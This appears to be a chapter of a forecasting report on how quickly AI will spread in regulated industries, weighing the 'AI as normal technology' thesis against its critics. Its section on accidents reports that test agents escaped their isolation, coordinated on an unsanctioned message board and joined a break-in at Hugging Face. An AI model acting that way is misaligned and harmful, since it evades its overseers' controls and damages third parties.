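*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a much shorter delay for medicine. It reports that AI which matches human diagnostic accuracy in research often needs three to five more years before widespread deployment, for approval, integration into clinics and training doctors. By comparison, it reports that coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years of release.

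Bengio and colleagues cite *Why Is AI Adoption in Health Care Lagging?*, a 2022 Brookings Institution essay by Avi Goldfarb and Florenta Teodoridis, for the three to five years. The essay predates ChatGPT and most of the evidence on how hospitals use AI. Bengio and colleagues don't say what share of hospitals or patients would count as widespread.

If it means half, the estimate of three to five years is too short for every medical technology in the table with a known approval date. CAD and surgical robots each took about eight years from approval to reach half, and their developers had already spent time on research and testing. Five years after approval, IDx-DR had reached well under 1% of diabetics. Three to five years is closer to the take-off lag of the successful devices, so it may be a fair estimate of how long a successful product takes to reach its first 10% of users.

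For self-driving cars, Bengio and colleagues cite a 2025 Forecasting Research Institute panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events in general. The experts expected deployment to still be limited in 2030 because of cultural resistance, missing infrastructure and opposition from regulators. This is consistent with the base rates, since Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in 2020 and a take-off lag as long as that of positive train control would last until 2030.

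In April and May 2026, the institute's panel forecast something much broader, which was when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. These are forecasts of ability, so any approval and take-off lags in regulated work would delay adoption further, unless organisations began adopting earlier versions first. Renewing a routine prescription requires far less ability than meeting that standard, so hospitals could well be using AI for renewals by 2041 even if the panel is right.

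## Could more capable AI break the historical pattern?

The middle forecast for prescription software is that half of American hospitals will use it by 2041. This assumes that AI will meet the same delays as earlier automation. Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known argument for this assumption. Their critics expect more capable AI to remove many of the causes of delay.

The forecast allows five years for approval, six for take-off and four for the climb from 10% to 50%, which is half of an eight-year 10–90 time. Halving the take-off lag would bring the date of 50% adoption forward by three years, compared with only two for halving the 10–90 time.

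### AI as normal technology

In an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor separate steps that people often treat as one. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model, and innovation turns it into products people can use. Adoption and diffusion follow. Each step has its own limits on how fast it can happen, so faster invention doesn't necessarily speed up the rest.

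"AI as Normal Technology" compares AI with electricity, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors did little for productivity. Factories gained from them only after owners rearranged the buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and organised workers.

In safety-critical work, developers also need real-world use to improve the product. Self-driving cars collected data on the road, and developers used it to improve the software so the cars could drive in harder conditions. The game-playing program AlphaZero completed a similar cycle in a few hours by playing against itself. Cars took more than two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone, so developers could expand their tests only gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore predict that AI will keep spreading slowly in high-stakes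 tasks, however fast the methods improve.

A follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that making a product available to everyone doesn't mean everyone uses it. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day.

*What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) reports that over about two years of model releases, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan's team measured reliability by consistency, robustness to small changes, awareness of mistakes and the harm done by failures. An AI agent that completes 70% of its tasks might succeed at the same 70% every time, or it might fail at any task without warning. A company could safely automate those tasks in the first case but nothing in the second, yet the usual tests give both agents the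 same score.

Narayanan concludes that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: general-purpose, automated and used where the stakes are high. Much of the automation in regulated industries fits this rule. A digital relay is automated and high-stakes but does one narrow job, while a chatbot that helps a doctor with a diagnosis is general-purpose but leaves the decision to the doctor. The rule would stop applying if reliability caught up with accuracy, and Narayanan hopes reliability will keep improving.

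By November 2026 the emphasis had moved towards removing the delays. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but they also ask whether regulators could speed up drug testing, for example by replacing some of it with computer simulation. If they could, the historical delays are partly due to policy, and a base rate can't predict when policy will change.

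### The critics

The most detailed reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious organisations, but the most aggressive adopters will set the pace of adoption. A hospital needs meetings, a contract and staff training before it can install a tool that predicts sepsis, while a doctor can open a chatbot and ask for advice. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

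The 76% figure for doctors is hard to reconcile with the American Medical Association's survey, in which about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024. The questions probably covered different uses. But even if 76% is right, these doctors were making the decisions themselves. An enthusiastic doctor can't authorise software to prescribe on a hospital's behalf, because the hospital's management makes that decision.

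In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calls slow diffusion "cope", an excuse for models that still lack the necessary abilities. He argues that AI as capable as a person would be easier to take on than a new employee, because it could read a company's files in minutes and the company could copy a version it already trusted. He quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who asks how highly skilled immigrants manage to join the economy immediately.

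Skilled workers who move to a new country often can't start regulated work quickly. A surgeon who trained abroad usually has to pass American examinations and repeat years of residency before practising in the United States. The surgeon may already have all the necessary skill, so the delay comes from licensing. Such delays undermine the claim in *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) that the whole dispute comes down to whether AI can match the full range of human abilities. Patel's argument is much stronger for a bank's back office or a hospital's billing department, where nobody needs a licence.

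*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 post, objects that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about AI. That is a fair criticism of using slow adoption to judge how important AI will become, but a forecast of what hospitals and power companies will do depends on how institutions behave. The post also treats social media, search engines and smartphones as better comparisons for AI than the personal computer. Those three technologies spread quickly, but they didn't need a safety regulator's approval or take over a licensed professional's decisions.

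The two sides disagree less about the next few years than about what follows. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they agree that AI will spread gradually until "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything as well as the best people, but faster and cheaper. They also agree that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, its effects will not be normal. The three AI 2027 authors gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for the development of strong AGI. All three dates fall before 2041, so the middle forecast for prescription renewals depends partly on strong AGI arriving later than they expect, or on licensing still causing delays after it arrives.

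Both sides also thought that AI might still be unsuitable in 2029 for work that requires very high assurance. But they may have been too cautious about reliability, as they were about science. They expected that AI would not be discovering new science independently by early 2029, and by 2026 an OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry.

### Installed computers and falling prices

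Unlike digital relays or robots, most AI needs no new equipment at the customer's site. Nearly every American hospital has an electronic record system, and the system's supplier can add an AI function in an update. This removes the wait for old hardware to wear out. That wait gave relays a 10–90 time of about 24 years.

More capable AI has less of an advantage where the work ends in a physical device. AI can recommend a new setting for an electromechanical relay within seconds, but a technician still has to drive to the substation and adjust it. Most American reactors still have analogue protection systems, which software updates can't change. Even the AI Futures Project concedes that industrial uses face more barriers, especially where they require robots or refitted factories. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* similarly predicts that physical work in scientific research will advance less than digital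 work by 2030. It adds that companies will then have strong incentives to speed up the physical steps.

The cost of reaching a given AI benchmark score has also fallen 13-fold a year, four times as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing did, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in early 2025 and about 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), puts the average fall at about 47% a quarter, which would bring a price down to about 8% of its original level in a year.

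Computing is only part of the cost of using AI. Suppose a hospital spends $1 million a year on an AI system, including $100,000 on computing and the rest on integration, training and supervision. If computing becomes 13 times cheaper, the hospital saves about $92,000, or 9% of the total. Earlier buyers didn't always respond to much larger savings. Dynamic line rating stalled although it was cheap and promised large savings, while surgical robots spread at prices above $1 million.

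Cheap computing might help more by improving reliability, because a hospital could afford to have several models check each decision. That works best if the models make different mistakes. Several copies of one model could all miss the same dangerous drug interaction, just as one software bug could disable all four channels of a reactor protection system.

### Compliance work and new entrants

AI can also do some of the work that causes delay, such as drafting licence applications, tracing requirements through software, writing tests and connecting a product to a hospital's other systems. The AI Futures Project suggests that superintelligent AI could influence bureaucracies to cut red tape.

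The limit on this kind of acceleration is easy to calculate. If W is the time spent on work that AI can speed up, k is how many times faster it becomes, and C is the time that can't be shortened, the project takes

T = W/k + C

Duke Energy, its supplier and the nuclear regulator spent 59 months on the two Oconee reviews and the design work between them. Another 47 months passed before the last reactor had its new system, much of it because Duke could install equipment only during refuelling shutdowns. If AI had made the first part ten times faster and left the second unchanged, the project would have taken about 53 months, half the actual 106. The improvement might have been smaller in practice, because the 59 months also included tests that take time to run.

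Medical trials have a similar minimum duration. A trial that measures patients' recovery after 12 months can't finish in six, however quickly AI analyses the results. Narayanan notes that trials for a new treatment often take 10 to 15 years and involve thousands of people. Diagnostic software can be quicker to test because researchers can run it on old scans. But mammography CAD did well on selected scans and then failed to improve results in ordinary practice.

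New companies could bypass established ones that are slow to change. Waymo didn't have to persuade taxi companies to buy its software, and Doctronic renews prescriptions in Utah without waiting for hospitals to adopt it. A new company can design its operations around AI from the start, so it avoids the reorganisation that delayed factories' switch to electricity.

More capable AI still needs permission. Waymo needed two kinds of permit in California, and Kapoor and colleagues cite bans on AI legal advice as a case of rules that protect existing professions. New reactors have no old controls to replace, but they take a long time to license and build. The two that opened at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 had digital protection systems from the start, but their owners had applied for the licences in 2008.

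New entrants also make the forecast harder to score. If most patients renewed their prescriptions through companies like Doctronic, AI would have taken over the task even if few hospitals used it.

### Cyberattacks

Attackers can adopt AI without certification or procurement, as Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) point out in their reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), Thompson accepts their view of the labour market but considers AI's risks abnormal. If AI can attack a power company within seconds, staff may not have time to approve each defensive step. Utilities let protective relays act without approval for the same reason.

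CyberScoop reported in November 2026 that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in cyberattacks since September, as attackers combined automated tools with cheap AI models. The Centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. A hospital can therefore do a great deal to protect itself by installing updates promptly and restricting access, without giving an AI agent control of its network.

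Pressure from cyberattacks could also slow the adoption of AI. A power company worried about intruders might disconnect its control systems from outside networks, which would make it harder to use AI there. A defensive agent that wrongly disconnects an office computer causes an inconvenience, but the same mistake in a control room could leave operators unable to monitor the grid. So cyberattacks will probably lead organisations to give AI more authority over security software first, with little direct effect on how they treat patients or run power plants.

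### Changes in the rules

Governments can shorten the approval lag directly, and in 2025 and 2026 some of them tried. Others added new restrictions.

| Date | Authority | Change | Likely effect on approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | California | A doctor or other qualified professional, not software alone, must decide when a health insurer denies care as medically unnecessary | Slower |
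| May 2025 | US president | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must set fixed deadlines for licensing decisions | Faster |
| August 2025 | Illinois | AI may not provide psychotherapy or make therapeutic decisions | Slower |
| January 2026 | FDA | More software that advises doctors can avoid review as a medical device | Faster |
| January 2026 | Utah | One company's software may renew some prescriptions without a doctor's approval | Faster |

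The nuclear deadlines could matter a lot for projects like Limerick, where the regulator took 39 months. The order sets an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors. But a deadline doesn't make an incomplete application safer to approve, and Duke had to withdraw its first application.

Only Utah's change let software act alone in treating patients. The FDA's new policy covers advice that a doctor can check, while the California and Illinois laws restrict decisions by software. These five changes therefore make it easier to sell AI that assists professionals, but they don't show a general move towards letting it replace their judgement. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considers unlawful. The order can't repeal those laws, so its effect depends on the courts and Congress.

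### Liability, changing models and unexplained decisions

Other features of AI could make it spread more slowly than earlier automation. A commentary in Fortune (2025) argues that many AI projects stall because nobody has settled who is accountable, which leaves individual users to judge the output and manage the errors. The commentary doesn't measure this effect, but the history of mortgage software supports the explanation. Lenders adopted Loan Prospector within a few years, and Freddie Mac's promise to buy the loans the software accepted relieved them of most of the risk of a bad decision.

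AI suppliers could make a similar promise, and Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers its software. But since January 2026, insurers in the United States have been able to use standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. A hospital that can't insure a system is likely to keep a doctor in charge of it.

AI models also change much more often than relays or aircraft equipment. If a supplier replaces its model every six months and a regulator takes two years to review it, the approved version will be four generations old when it goes on sale. Duke had a milder version of this problem at Oconee, where it had to explain every change to the equipment since an approval eight years earlier. The FDA now lets manufacturers get a plan of specified changes approved in advance and then make those changes without a new application. This suits a scan-reading program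 whose maker wants to retrain it on more scans, but it is less useful for a general-purpose model, because the developer may not be able to specify in advance how the next version will behave.

A model's decisions can also be hard to explain. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) objects to Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison on these grounds, calling AI "far more unknowable" than electricity or the internet. American lenders must give rejected applicants the specific reasons, so a bank can't use a credit model that produces only a yes or a no. This helps explain why simple regression models have lasted so long.

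Regulators don't always demand an explanation, however. The FDA authorised IDx-DR to diagnose eye disease mainly because it performed well in a trial. The trial could substitute for an explanation because the software answers one question about one kind of image. No trial could cover everything a general-purpose agent might encounter in a hospital, so the lack of an explanation will probably delay such agents more than single-purpose diagnostic tools.

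### Accidents

Accidents have sped up automation when people believed it would have prevented them, and slowed it down when it was to blame. Fatal collisions led Congress to require positive train control and collision avoidance systems in aircraft. But after flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the FAA grounded the plane for 20 months and Congress tightened the certification process for new aircraft.

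Regulators have rarely banned a whole technology after an accident. Automated trading probably played a part in the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices briefly collapsed. Regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move sharply, and automated trading continued. In California, Cruise lost its driverless permits in 2023, but Waymo kept its own.

In the most prominent recent case, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

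So far, the break-in has had no visible effect on ordinary AI use in regulated industries. In the Census Bureau's survey, the share of American health care businesses using AI reached its highest recorded level in early October. Lambert (2026) writes in *When will average people feel AI's impact?* that many people had heard of the incident but didn't know what to make of it. However, the survey counts a business as using AI if a clerk drafts letters with a chatbot, and the incident is more relevant to agents that act without approval. No published survey has measured, both before and after the break-in, what banks or hospitals allow such agents to do.

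The lawsuit could speed up or slow adoption. If courts make developers pay for the damage their agents cause, hospitals and banks may feel safer using the agents. But developers might then restrict what their agents can do or refuse to supply them for high-risk work. An accident that killed patients would probably have a much larger effect, since regulators could suspend every similar product while they investigated.

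### What would confirm each argument

Each observation below relates to a particular delay, so it would be better evidence than a general rise in chatbot use, which would not settle any of these arguments.

| Argument | Effect on the forecast | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| AI runs on installed computers | Shorter 10–90 time | An AI function in hospital record systems goes from 10% to 50% of hospitals in under two years |
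| AI is getting cheaper | Shorter 10–90 time | Small hospitals and utilities adopt as early as large ones |
| AI does compliance work | Shorter approval lag | A plant gets a licence for digital reactor protection within a year, after the usual tests |
| New companies bypass old ones | Shorter take-off lag | Companies like Doctronic handle 10% of a state's prescription renewals |
| Cyberattacks force automation | Shorter take-off lag | Utilities let AI isolate equipment without approval and give attacks as the reason |
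| Governments loosen rules | Shorter approval lag | Several states turn waivers like Utah's into permanent law |
| Liability deters buyers | Longer take-off lag | Hospitals leave approved autonomous software unused because they can't insure it |
| Models change after approval | Longer approval lag | Suppliers withhold better versions to avoid a new review |
| Decisions are hard to explain | Longer approval lag | A regulator rejects software that passed its accuracy trial |
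| Accidents provoke a reaction | Longer approval lag, lower chance of ever reaching 50% | Regulators suspend a whole type of AI system, not one company's product |
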